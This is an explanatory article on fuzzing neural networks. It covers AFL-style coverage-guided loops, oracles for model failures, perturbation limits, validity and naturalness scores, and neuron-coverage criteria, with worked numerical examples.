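# Coverage-Guided and Saliency-Guided Fuzzing of Machine Learning Models

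## What fuzzing is and why neural networks need a different version

Fuzzing is a form of automated software testing that runs a system on a very large number of altered inputs and watches for failures. The name dates from 1988, when Barton Miller, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, had students feed random data to standard Unix command-line utilities. They crashed between 25 and 33 percent of the utilities they tried. Security researchers now use fuzzers routinely, and one fuzzer found most of the 2014 Shellshock vulnerabilities in Bash, a widely used Unix shell.

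Since 2017, researchers have also fuzzed neural networks, the kind of machine learning model behind image classifiers and language models. The basic procedure is the same, but neural networks lack the obvious sign of failure and the easily computed measure of progress that make fuzzing work on ordinary software.

### The software loop

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, set the pattern for many later fuzzers. The tester supplies a program and at least one sample input, the seed. AFL maintains a corpus, the growing set of inputs it will go on altering, which at the start holds only the seeds. The cycle, as AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* describes it (AFL++ is the version of AFL that a community of developers now maintains), goes roughly like this:

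1. Take an input from the corpus.
2. Mutate it: flip some bits, overwrite a few bytes, delete or duplicate a block.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the run reached code that no earlier run had reached, add the mutated input to the corpus.
5. If the program crashed or hung, save the input for a person to look at.
6. Go back to step 1.

A healthy fuzzing run executes the target program more than 500 times a second, and most jobs last days or weeks. AFL favors small, fast corpus inputs that together exercise everything seen so far. Many later fuzzers give each input a weight, called its energy, that sets how often they pick it.

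Step 4 depends on code coverage, a measure of how much of a program's code a set of inputs has executed. The simplest version counts lines. AFL counts edges, the jumps from one block of code to the next, because two runs can visit the same blocks in a different order. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E cover the same blocks, but the second makes three jumps that the first doesn't. AFL records the jumps by inserting a few instructions at every branch point when it compiles the program.

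*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which brought coverage to neural networks, illustrates why coverage matters with a program that misbehaves only when its input equals the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. Random 32-bit inputs would trigger the bug about once in 4.3 billion tries, but a coverage report immediately shows that one branch has never run.

Coverage feedback can help a fuzzer reach much more of a program. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which documents the original tool, reports an experiment on GNU patch, a utility that applies lists of edits to text files. The seed, a dummy text file, exercised 163 edges. Blind fuzzing, which mutates without any feedback, reached 265 edges in a comparable number of cycles, and AFL reached 2,597. This is one program, measured by the tool's own developer. The gap was much smaller in a second experiment, which started from a valid patch file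 and left out the random mutations. There, blind fuzzing reached 1,409 edges and guided fuzzing reached 2,040. These results fit the idea that feedback helps most when the seeds are poor and the search has to discover the input format, though the second experiment changed both the seed and the mutations. Gutmann (2016) recounts the best-known demonstration, in which AFL produced valid JPEG image files from a text file containing the word "hello".

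### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers as input (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) and passes them through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A very common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are.

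Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) give a toy network in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose its two inputs are 0 and 1. The first neuron in the next layer has weights 4 and 1, so its sum is 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 and its activation is 1. The second has weights 0 and −2, which give a sum of −2. ReLU turns that into 0, so the neuron is inactive on this input. The third has weights −1 and 1, and its activation is 1. The following layer receives 1, 0 and 1 as its inputs, and each later layer is computed the same way.

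The last layer of a classifier has one neuron for each class. The values of these neurons are the class scores, and the network's label for the input is the class with the highest score. A function called softmax usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12. People read these numbers as probabilities and call the largest one the network's confidence, but it is calculated only from the scores, and a wrong answer can have a confidence of 0.99.

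A forward pass computes the scores from the input. A backward pass runs the other way and computes a gradient. In fuzzing, this is usually the gradient with respect to the input, which has one number for each input value, giving how fast some chosen output would rise if that input value rose slightly. In the toy network, the first neuron's sum is 4 times the first input plus the second input, so its gradient is (4, 1), and raising the first input by 0.01 adds 0.04 to the sum. For neurons in later layers, the chain rule combines these rates layer by layer. The third neuron in the next layer has weights −1, 4 and 9 and a sum of 8. Its gradient is (−13, 8), so lowering the first input and raising the second increases its value.

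Training uses the same calculus but holds the input fixed and changes the weights, and it takes far longer. Pei and colleagues reported that training VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, took up to seven days on a single graphics card of the time, while computing a prediction and its gradient took about 120 milliseconds per image. A tester can therefore run a great many tests.

Verification aims to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some region. Huang and colleagues explain that this rarely works on full-size networks because even simple properties lead to NP-hard problems, for which no known method stays fast as the network grows. In 2018, the available techniques either handled small networks or gave approximate bounds. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) add in *TensorFuzz* that a verifier such as ReluPlex analyzes an idealized network with exact arithmetic, while real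 hardware rounds its numbers. Testing runs the software that will actually be used, but passing the tests doesn't prove that the network behaves correctly on untested inputs.

### Two obstacles

An oracle is the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. AFL's oracle is a crash or a hang, which takes no effort to write and applies to nearly any program. A neural network that misclassifies an image returns the wrong answer in the same format and just as quickly as a right one, so checking for crashes and hangs misses the error. Pei and colleagues show two road images that they fed to a steering network built on Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving design. The second image is a slightly darker copy of the first. The network correctly steers left on the first image but steers right, into the guardrail, on the second, and the software keeps running without reporting an error.

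Numerical errors are the exception. When a calculation goes badly enough wrong, a network can output NaN ("not a number"), which a fuzzer can detect as easily as a crash. Odena and Goodfellow trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and deliberately used a badly written loss function. The classifier reached 98% accuracy on validation data, and no MNIST image triggered a numerical error, but their fuzzer quickly found inputs that did, starting from several random points. The experiment shows that fuzzing can catch rare faults that a test set misses, although this fault was planted. It covers only the small class of failures that are unmistakable when they occur, and the tester still has to write the oracle for ordinary wrong answers.

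The other obstacle is that code coverage is almost useless for testing a network. A basic network is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by the same simple operation on every element. The underlying software does contain branches, but Odena and Goodfellow point out that many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which is the same for every input. The network therefore runs much the same code on a photograph it labels correctly as on one it gets wrong, with different numbers. Step 4 of the loop stops working because, after the first input or two, almost no input reaches new code.

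Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets. They ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each network and recorded which lines of the Python code executed. They also computed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. They set the threshold at 0.75 and rescaled activations to between 0 and 1 where layers had different ranges.

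| Dataset | Inputs | Line coverage | Neuron coverage (three networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100% | 32.7%, 33.1%, 25.7% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 100% | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.3% |
| Driving | road video frames | 100% | 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9% |
| Contagio/VirusTotal | PDF files, some malicious | 100% | 19.8%, 17.3%, 17.3% |
| Drebin | Android apps, some malicious | 100% | 16.8%, 10%, 28.6% |

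A single random input was enough for full line coverage of most of the networks. The test is crude because it counts only lines of Python, while compiled libraries do the heavy arithmetic. Counting branches inside those libraries would probably not fix the measure, for the reason Odena and Goodfellow give.

Pei and colleagues also read the table as evidence that neuron coverage is a much better measure, but this part of their argument is weaker. The low figures show that neuron coverage has room to rise as tests are added, but not that inputs which raise it are more likely to expose a mistake. Researchers have argued about that ever since.

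### Small changes and levels of access

The mutations also have to change. AFL flips bits without regard to what they mean, which suits a program that should survive any file. Doing the same to a photograph soon produces noise, and a classifier's output on noise is little evidence of its quality. *DeepHunter* (2018), one of the early fuzzers for networks, describes a trade-off in which tiny changes keep the image meaningful but seldom cause a failure, while large ones cause many meaningless failures.

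The usual remedy is a perturbation budget, a limit on how far a mutated input may lie from its seed. The limit most often applies to each pixel separately. With a budget of 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Formally, a mutated input x′ of a seed x must satisfy |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, where ε is the budget. When Odena and Goodfellow apply such a limit, they measure the distance from the original seed rather than from the input just mutated, because a long chain of small steps could otherwise move the input arbitrarily far from the seed.

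An adversarial example is a failure caused by a small, deliberate change to an input the model had handled correctly. The definition from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also requires that the attacker choose the new prediction. Testers generally use a looser definition. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026), for example, counts any change of class within the permitted region as a violation. A failure-inducing input is a broader category that covers any allowed input the oracle marks as a failure, including an unaltered photograph that the model gets wrong.

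How a tester can search for such inputs depends on their access to the model. In black-box testing, the tester can submit inputs and read outputs but knows nothing about the internals. Customers using a model over the internet normally have this level of access. In white-box testing, the tester has full access, including to weights, activations and gradients. In grey-box testing, the tester has partial access to the internals.

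The terms "grey-box" and "white-box" are used inconsistently. AFL counts as a grey-box fuzzer because it records which branches ran without analyzing the program's logic. NIST, which classifies attackers by what they know, also uses "grey-box" for an attacker who has the model and its weights but not the training data. Zhang and Sui treat the network as a grey box, although some of their mutations use gradients. Pei and colleagues describe much the same access as white-box. When planning a test, it is more useful to ask whether activations can be read and whether a backward pass is possible.

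With that access, researchers have two main ways to guide the search. Coverage guidance keeps a mutated input for further mutation when it produces activations unlike those from earlier inputs. Saliency guidance chooses where to mutate using a saliency map, which scores each part of the input by how much the model's decision is estimated to depend on it. For example, the fuzzer *XMutant* (2025) picks the feature to alter at random, favoring those with high scores. Coverage guidance replaces the test in step 4 of AFL's loop and saliency guidance changes the mutation in step 2, so a fuzzer can use either or both.

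## Deciding what counts as a failure and which inputs are allowed

Before a search starts, the tester has to choose an oracle (the rule for what counts as a failure) and limit which inputs the fuzzer may try, because the number of failures depends on both.

### Oracles

An ideal oracle would compare the model's answer with the correct one, but nobody has labeled the images a fuzzer generates. Existing oracles work around this in different ways.

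Differential testing, which Pei and colleagues used in DeepXplore, compares the outputs of several models built for the same task. If two digit classifiers label an image as a 5 and a third labels it as a 3, at least one of them is wrong. As *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes, the disagreement doesn't show which one, and a majority vote can pick the wrong label. The method also needs at least two models, takes longer to find disagreements when the models are nearly identical, and misses any mistake they all make. Pei and colleagues expected shared mistakes to be rare because different teams build and train most networks independently. This argument is weaker when the models were trained on the same dataset, since its gaps and mislabeled examples can cause the same mistakes in all of them.

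A related oracle compares a model with its own compressed copy. Engineers often quantize a network, storing its weights and doing its arithmetic with fewer bits, so that it can run on a phone. Odena and Goodfellow cut an MNIST classifier from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images, but the fuzzer found disagreements near about 70% of the images it started from, changing each pixel by at most 0.4. A disagreement shows that compression changed the model's behavior, though the original may be the one that is wrong. The number of disagreements also doesn't reliably show how much precision the copy has lost. When *DeepHunter* truncated 1%, 50% or all of a network's weights, full truncation sometimes produced fewer failures than partial truncation.

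A fuzzer can detect numerical errors without a label or a second model. A NaN is a software fault whatever the image shows, although it matters less if the image that caused it could never reach the model in deployment.

Many image fuzzers use a changed prediction as the oracle. The fuzzer makes a mutation that should preserve the image's meaning, such as a slight change in brightness, and reports a failure if the model's label changes. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, because it checks a known relation between two outputs instead of comparing an output with the correct one. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) starts only from images that the model labels correctly. Otherwise, a mutation that turned a wrong answer into the right one would count as a failure.

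A changed prediction shows that the model is unstable near the seed, but it is an error only if the true label is unchanged. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) therefore classifies what this oracle finds as violations of stability rather than of correctness. Suppose the model reads a handwritten 5 correctly and reads the mutated version as a 6. The model is wrong if people still see a 5. But if the mutation closed the lower loop and people now see a 6, the model is right and the oracle still reports a failure.

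A formal specification states the same requirement precisely. In the version that Zhang and Sui use, it has two parts. The input part is a box, a lower and an upper bound for every input value: lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ. The output part requires a positive margin. If c* is the class the model gave the seed and f(x) is the list of class scores, the margin is

margin(x) = min over c ≠ c* of [f(x) for c* − f(x) for c],

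which is the score of the original class minus the highest score among the others. Any input inside the box with a margin of zero or less violates the specification.

Suppose a model with three classes gives a seed the scores (2.1, 1.9, 0.3). The first class has the highest score, and the margin is 2.1 − 1.9 = 0.2. After a mutation the scores are (1.8, 1.95, 0.4). The margin is now 1.8 − 1.95 = −0.15, which is a violation if the mutated input lies inside the box. If one pixel is 0.40 in the seed and the budget is 0.03, the box allows values from 0.37 to 0.43 for that pixel. If the mutation pushes the pixel to 0.46, the fuzzer has to clip it back to 0.43 before it runs the network. Scores from the unclipped image can't establish a violation, because it might disappear at 0.43. Zhang and Sui avoid this problem by adding the clipping step to the network as an extra first layer.

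The output part can also require a minimum margin above zero or a range for a numerical output, among other things. Zhang and Sui's fuzzer reads specifications in VNNLib, a format that verification tools also use, so the same file can be used with both. A single counterexample proves that the model breaks the specification. Requiring the same label throughout the box makes sense only if every input in it has the same true label, which whoever defined the box usually has to assume.

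### How often the true label survives

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested that assumption on five tools that generate test images. They showed 220 people images that a classifier had labeled differently than expected, with two people judging each image. They called an image valid if a person could confidently assign it one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is therefore invalid for an animal classifier, even though the classifier will still label it as an animal.

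Automatic checks accepted 84% of the images as valid, but a valid image may no longer match its original label. For example, in SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, an image whose digit has turned from a 5 into a 1 still shows a valid house number, even though its label has changed. The table gives the share of valid images that human judges said kept their original label.

| Tool | What it alters | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
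|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels (lighting, patches) | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | pixels (faint noise) | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | the internal code of an image-generating model | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | early layers of an image-generating model | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | the outline of the digit | 93% | 9% | not run |

Checking validity and labels can greatly reduce a failure count. Sinvad produced 100 SVHN images that its own oracle counted as failures. The two judges agreed on the validity of 74 and called 67 of those valid. If 9% of the valid images kept their label, only about 6 of the 100 were confirmed errors. The study was small, with 100 images per tool on MNIST and SVHN and 20 on ImageNet, all from a single class per dataset. SVHN images are also blurry enough that people often disagree about them. Even so, the 50% figure for DLFuzz suggests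 that faint pixel noise doesn't guarantee an unchanged label.

Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, offer a partial remedy that needs no new human judgments. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each labeled input. Where the ball around an input labeled 5 overlaps one around an input labeled 6, the true label is uncertain, so their tool reports no failures there. This also answers an old objection to robustness testing, that every classifier must change its output somewhere. The remedy works only near boundaries that the labeled data reveals, so a tester still needs people to label a random sample of the reported failures.

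### Limits on the input

The simplest limit is a per-pixel budget, combined with the range of values a pixel can take. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.99 with a budget of 0.03 can go down to 0.96 but only up to 1. Odena and Goodfellow clip to the range of the training images. Duan and colleagues deliberately allow values up to 10% of the range beyond either end, so the same pixels may reach −0.1 or 1.1. An ordinary image file can't store those values, so anyone who finds a failure outside the normal range should clip the image and run the model again.

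Downing and Bultan compared clipping out-of-range samples with rejecting them. Rejection kept the sampling uniform but wasted a great deal of effort. Clipping found more failures and more kinds of failure, but it bunched the samples along the edges of the allowed region. Clipping is therefore better suited to searching for failures than to estimating what fraction of the region fails.

For data other than images, using one budget for every value rarely makes sense. If one input is a temperature in degrees and another is a pressure in pascals, a change of 5 may be large for the first and negligible for the second. Per-dimension bounds, which Zhang and Sui's specifications support, give each value its own interval. They can also rule out impossible inputs, such as a negative weight.

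Pixel budgets fail for rotations. Turning a digit by a few degrees changes many pixels a lot, yet people read the same digit. *DeepHunter* therefore separates four transformations that change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) from four that move pixels (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). A chain of mutations may contain only one pixel-moving step, because several in a row tend to produce meaningless images. Value changes may repeat under this rule:

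- If the number of changed pixels is below a fraction α of the image, those pixels may change by any amount.
- Otherwise, every change must stay below β × 255 on the 0-to-255 scale.

With illustrative settings of α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, a 784-pixel MNIST image may have up to 15 pixels changed by any amount, or any number of pixels changed by less than 51. After rotating an image, *DeepHunter* measures further changes against a rotated copy of the original, so that the pixels line up. Allowing unlimited changes to 15 pixels looks risky for small images, since that might be enough to close the loop of a 5 and make it look like a 6.

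Vekariya and colleagues set no pixel limits. Their mutations imitate fog, rain, motion blur and changes in lighting, all conditions that a car's camera will encounter. These effects change the whole image and can exceed any strict pixel limit. The only limit is the strength setting of each effect, so a person has to check that the traffic sign is still legible at the strongest setting.

### Automatic scores of naturalness and similarity

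Looking at thousands of images is slow, so researchers also use automatic scores, some of which check images individually. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators, each built on a network that learns to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images. The validator rejects an image that the network rebuilds badly. The validators matched human judgment 78% of the time on average, but on DeepXplore's MNIST images the better one did so only 16% of the time, mostly because it rejected readable digits on backgrounds that weren't quite black. On ImageNet, both accepted every Sinvad image, although human judges rated only 60% valid among the images they agreed on. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed, so *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 human participants instead.

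Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images, such as the originals and the mutated versions. It runs both sets through Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and records the activations of one of its late layers. It summarizes each set of activations by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the values spread and vary together, as if they followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Then

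FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single activation, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the originals have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the mutated images have mean 3.5 and standard deviation 2, the distance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Lower values mean more similar sets.

FID needs far more images than most fuzzing experiments have. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) recommends more than 50,000 and warns that smaller samples overstate the distance. In *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), an estimate that should approach zero as the sample grows was still about 8.1 at 10,000 images, and the paper proves that FID has no unbiased estimator. Using equal numbers of images doesn't make a comparison fair, because the bias also depends on the source of the images, according to earlier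 work reviewed in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026). Compressing or resizing the images can also shift the score, as *FLD+* (2024) notes. FID's features are learned from ImageNet photographs, which makes them a doubtful basis for judging handwritten digits.

Duan and colleagues start fuzzing from 100 seeds per dataset, so even a very large set of mutated images contains only variations on those 100. Because FID describes a set of images as a whole, a good value also can't show that any particular failure is valid.

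Similarity scores compare each mutated image with its seed. Duan and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, to turn each image into a vector. Their score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, where 1 means they point in the same direction. On MNIST, the median for their fuzzer is around 0.90, but a 5 and a 6 in the same handwriting probably also score high. LPIPS instead measures the distance between two images in the features of an image classifier, so a lower score means the images are more similar.

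Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared four tools in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* and found that more failures generally went with less natural images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, DeepFault caused failures from 90% of seeds with an LPIPS of 0.61, while DeepHunter caused failures from 72% with an LPIPS of 0.23. On MNIST, however, the tool with the most failures also had the best LPIPS. The scores are most useful for detecting when a tool has stopped generating valid images. On ImageNet, Sinvad reached a 100% failure rate with invalid images, some of them entirely black, and its LPIPS of 0.94 was by far the worst in the study.

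### Counting failures

The most common measure, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), is the total number of failures found with a given amount of testing. This total depends heavily on what the fuzzer does after a failure, so totals from fuzzers that handle failures differently aren't comparable. *DeepHunter* sets a failure-inducing input aside and doesn't mutate it again. Zhang and Sui put the input back in the corpus with high energy to produce more like it. Duan and colleagues keep searching toward the same wrong class after finding the first failure.

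The share of seeds that yield at least one failure is harder to inflate. Vekariya and colleagues found that it ranged from about 7% to 78% depending on how the fuzzer picked its next input. Some papers also report the share of generated images that fail, and the two figures can differ widely. For *DeepHunter* on CIFAR-10, Mzoughi and colleagues measured 72% by seeds and 6% by generated images. The share of seeds also rises with more attempts per seed and a larger budget. It stops being informative once it reaches 100%, as it did for Duan and colleagues' fuzzer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

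Duan and colleagues measure variety by counting the distinct wrong classes among the failures. Downing and Bultan count pairs of true and predicted class, which separates cats labeled as dogs from dogs labeled as cats. With 10 classes there are 90 possible pairs. Time per failure is the running time divided by the total number of failures, so it has the same faults as that total and also depends on the hardware.

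Suppose two fuzzers test the same model for an hour each, with the same 100 seeds and the same limits.

| | Fuzzer A | Fuzzer B |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 3,000 | 600 |
| Seeds with at least one failure | 10 | 60 |
| Failures per failing seed | 300 | 10 |
| Time per failure | 1.2 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Time per failing seed | 6 minutes | 1 minute |

Fuzzer A finds more failures and takes less time per failure, but its 3,000 failures may amount to 10 weak spots, each reported 300 times with slightly different noise. B's result also shows that A missed at least 50 seeds with a failure nearby, perhaps because it hardly tried them. If the tester drew the seeds at random from the test set, they can estimate from B's result that about 60% of such images have a failure nearby with this search and these limits, give or take 10 percentage points for the sample of 100. A's count also depends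 heavily on a few seeds. If two of its ten seeds turn out to be digits that people can't read reliably, 600 of its failures no longer count, which is as many as B found altogether.

A would be better for someone who already knows which ten images matter and wants many variants of each to find out what triggers the mistake.

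## Choosing and computing a coverage measure

Once the tester has an oracle and a set of allowed inputs, they need a rule for deciding which mutated inputs to keep. A coverage criterion provides this rule by turning the model's activations into a score. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) gives a general recipe. The designer divides the network into units, such as single neurons, groups of neurons or connections between layers, and chooses a function that scores each unit from its activations over the whole test suite. Coverage is the sum of these scores, usually divided by the number of units. A mutated input counts as new if adding it to the suite raises coverage.

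Criteria disagree about which inputs are new, even for a layer with only four neurons and two inputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Input B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

### Criteria that count neurons

Neuron coverage is the simplest. For a set of neurons N, a test suite T and a threshold t,

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

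where out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. Pei and colleagues printed the formula with "for all" in place of "for at least one", but their experiments use "at least one", and so should anyone implementing it.

At a threshold of 0.5, input A activates neurons 1 and 4, so coverage is 2/4. Input B activates neuron 3 and raises coverage to 3/4, so a fuzzer would keep it. At a threshold of 0.25, A already activates neurons 1, 3 and 4. B activates only 3 and 4, so coverage stays at 3/4 and the fuzzer would discard it.

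Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with a range learned from training data. They run the training set through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. For k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), they cut that range into k equal sections:

KMNC(T) = (number of sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|).

If every neuron ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 2, each neuron has one section below 0.5 and one above. A reaches one section per neuron, or 4/8. B adds the lower sections of neurons 1 and 4 and the upper section of neuron 3, which raises coverage to 7/8. Its activation of 0.1 on neuron 2 falls in a section that A already reached. Low activations count as much as high ones in this measure, so an input can add coverage by producing a low activation.

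An input that keeps every neuron's activation within its training range covers exactly one of that neuron's k sections, so the input's k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) is always 1/k. *DeepGini* (2019) notes that almost all single inputs therefore tie. KMNC can measure what an input adds to a test suite, but it can't rank inputs individually.

Two related criteria measure activations outside the training range. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts the neurons that some input pushes above their recorded maximum, adds the neurons that some input pushes below their recorded minimum, and divides by 2|N|. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper side and divides by |N|. If neuron 1 had never exceeded 0.85 in training, A's value of 0.9 would give an NBC of 1/8 and a SNAC of 1/4. In a network with ReLU activations, NBC usually can't reach 100%, because a neuron that output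 0 on any training image can never go below its recorded minimum.

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one input. It uses no threshold or training data. With k = 1, A covers neuron 1 and B covers neuron 3, so B raises coverage from 1/4 to 2/4. Only the ranking within each layer matters, so differences in activation scale between layers don't affect coverage.

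Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of the k most active neurons in each layer. This measure can be too sensitive. On VGG-19, a large image classifier, 5,000 ImageNet photographs produced 4,999 different patterns with k = 1, so a fuzzer using the measure on that network would keep nearly every input. On LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons, 10,000 test images produced 76 patterns.

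### Distance from earlier inputs and from training data

Pei and colleagues motivate coverage with an imaginary classifier of cars and faces. One neuron detects noses and another detects red, and the network mistakes a clown for a car because few of its training images show a red nose. Neuron coverage wouldn't help find the clown, because a red car and an ordinary face would already have activated both neurons and the clown would add no coverage.

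The same happens in the four-neuron layer with a third input C, whose activations are 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6. C combines A's high value on neuron 1 with B's high value on neuron 3. It changes neither neuron coverage at 0.5 nor KMNC with two sections, because A or B has already reached every section C reaches.

The criterion in Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz can detect such combinations. The fuzzer stores a vector of activations for each input it keeps. A mutated input counts as new if its activation vector is farther than a chosen distance L from the nearest stored vector. A and B differ by 0.7, 0, 0.5 and 0.2 on the four neurons, so the distance between them is √(0.49 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.88. C is 0.5 from A and about 0.73 from B. With L = 0.4 the fuzzer keeps all three inputs, with L = 0.6 it keeps only A and B, and with L = 1 it keeps only A.

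Coverage is then the number of stored vectors, which has no upper limit. Odena and Goodfellow rejected the simpler rule of counting any different vector as new, because almost every input would pass. They use an approximate nearest-neighbor search to keep the lookup fast. They often got good results from tracking only the class scores before softmax, or the layer just before them. These vectors are short, and the method doesn't depend on the kind of network that produced them.

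*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) compares each input with the training data instead of with earlier test inputs. Its authors wanted a suite to range from inputs much like the training data to inputs very unlike it. They measure this in two ways, both of which *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) sets out. Likelihood-based surprise estimates how densely training inputs crowd around the new input x:

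density(x) = (1/M) × Σ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)),

where a(x) is the vector of activations in a chosen layer, the sum runs over the M training inputs xᵢ, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two vectors coincide. A low density means a surprising input. Distance-based surprise is a ratio of two distances, one to the closest training input of the same class and the other to the closest training input of any other class. Distances of 2 and 8 give a score of 0.25. The score rises as an input moves away from its own class.

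To turn either score into a coverage percentage, the tester sets an upper limit, divides the scale into equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that the suite reaches. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, used 1,000 buckets, with a limit of 2.0 for the distance-based version. Each input lands in at most one bucket, so a suite of 100 inputs can't score above 10% with that many buckets. Two quite different images that are equally surprising share a bucket, so the second doesn't raise coverage.

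### Neurons that drive the decision

All of these criteria treat a neuron that barely affects the prediction the same as one that determines it. Importance-driven coverage and neuron path coverage use layer-wise relevance propagation to distinguish the two. This technique passes the score of the predicted class back through the network, dividing it among the neurons that contributed. Each neuron's share is its relevance, and the relevances in each layer add up to the original score.

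To compute importance-driven coverage, the tester finds the most relevant neurons in one layer and groups each neuron's training activations into clusters. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes the score as the share of cluster combinations that the test suite triggers. Xie and colleagues used the top 12 neurons of the second-to-last layer. Even two clusters per neuron would give 4,096 combinations, so 1,000 test inputs could reach at most about 24% of them.

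Path coverage follows the decision through several layers. An early version, DeepPath, treats every chain of neurons across consecutive layers as a path and records which neurons along it are on or off. Three layers of 100 neurons contain a million chains with eight on/off states each. Xie and colleagues avoid this explosion by following only the relevant neurons:

1. For each training input, take the most relevant neurons in each layer until their combined relevance exceeds a fraction α of the class score. The result is the input's critical decision path.
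2. Group the paths of each predicted class into k clusters.
3. Merge each cluster into one abstract path, keeping the neurons that occur in more than a share β of its members.
4. Find the path of the test input. In each layer, compare it with every abstract path of the predicted class by dividing the number of neurons they share by the number that appear in either.
5. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into m buckets, and mark the bucket that each similarity falls into.

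The structure-based score is the number of marked buckets divided by (classes × k × layers × m). If a test input's path through the four-neuron layer is {1, 4} and the abstract path is {1, 3, 4}, the similarity is 2/3, which falls in the 134th of 200 buckets. The activation-based version replaces this overlap with the distance between the test input's activations along the abstract path and those of the most similar training input in the cluster.

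To choose α, Xie and colleagues set the neurons on each path to zero and checked whether the prediction changed. At α = 0.8 on an MNIST network, the paths held 12.8% of each layer on average. Zeroing them changed 95.8% of predictions, while zeroing all the other neurons changed 1.9%. The separation was poorer on an ImageNet classifier, where the paths took up 52% of each layer and zeroing the rest still changed 13.9% of predictions. Paths that wide are much less useful for explaining how the network reached a particular decision.

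### Spread within a layer and links between layers

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) drops thresholds and buckets altogether. Its criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), measures how widely a layer's activations spread and how they vary together. The variance of a neuron is its average squared distance from its own mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means, which is large when they rise and fall together. For a layer of m neurons,

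NLC of the layer = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where the sum includes each neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance. The network's score adds up the layers.

Input A alone has no spread, so it scores 0. Adding B gives variances of 0.1225, 0, 0.0625 and 0.01. The absolute values of the variances and covariances add up to 0.49, and dividing by 16 gives a score of about 0.031. Adding C lowers the score to about 0.021 because C's activations are close to those of A or B, so adding a test can reduce a suite's coverage.

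Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that this disqualifies NLC as a coverage criterion, because a new test can't undo what earlier tests exercised. They also object that adding up absolute values discards the structure the covariances were meant to capture. They give two examples that get the same score: in one, neuron 1 varies with neuron 2 and neuron 2 with neuron 3; in the other, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, twice as strongly.

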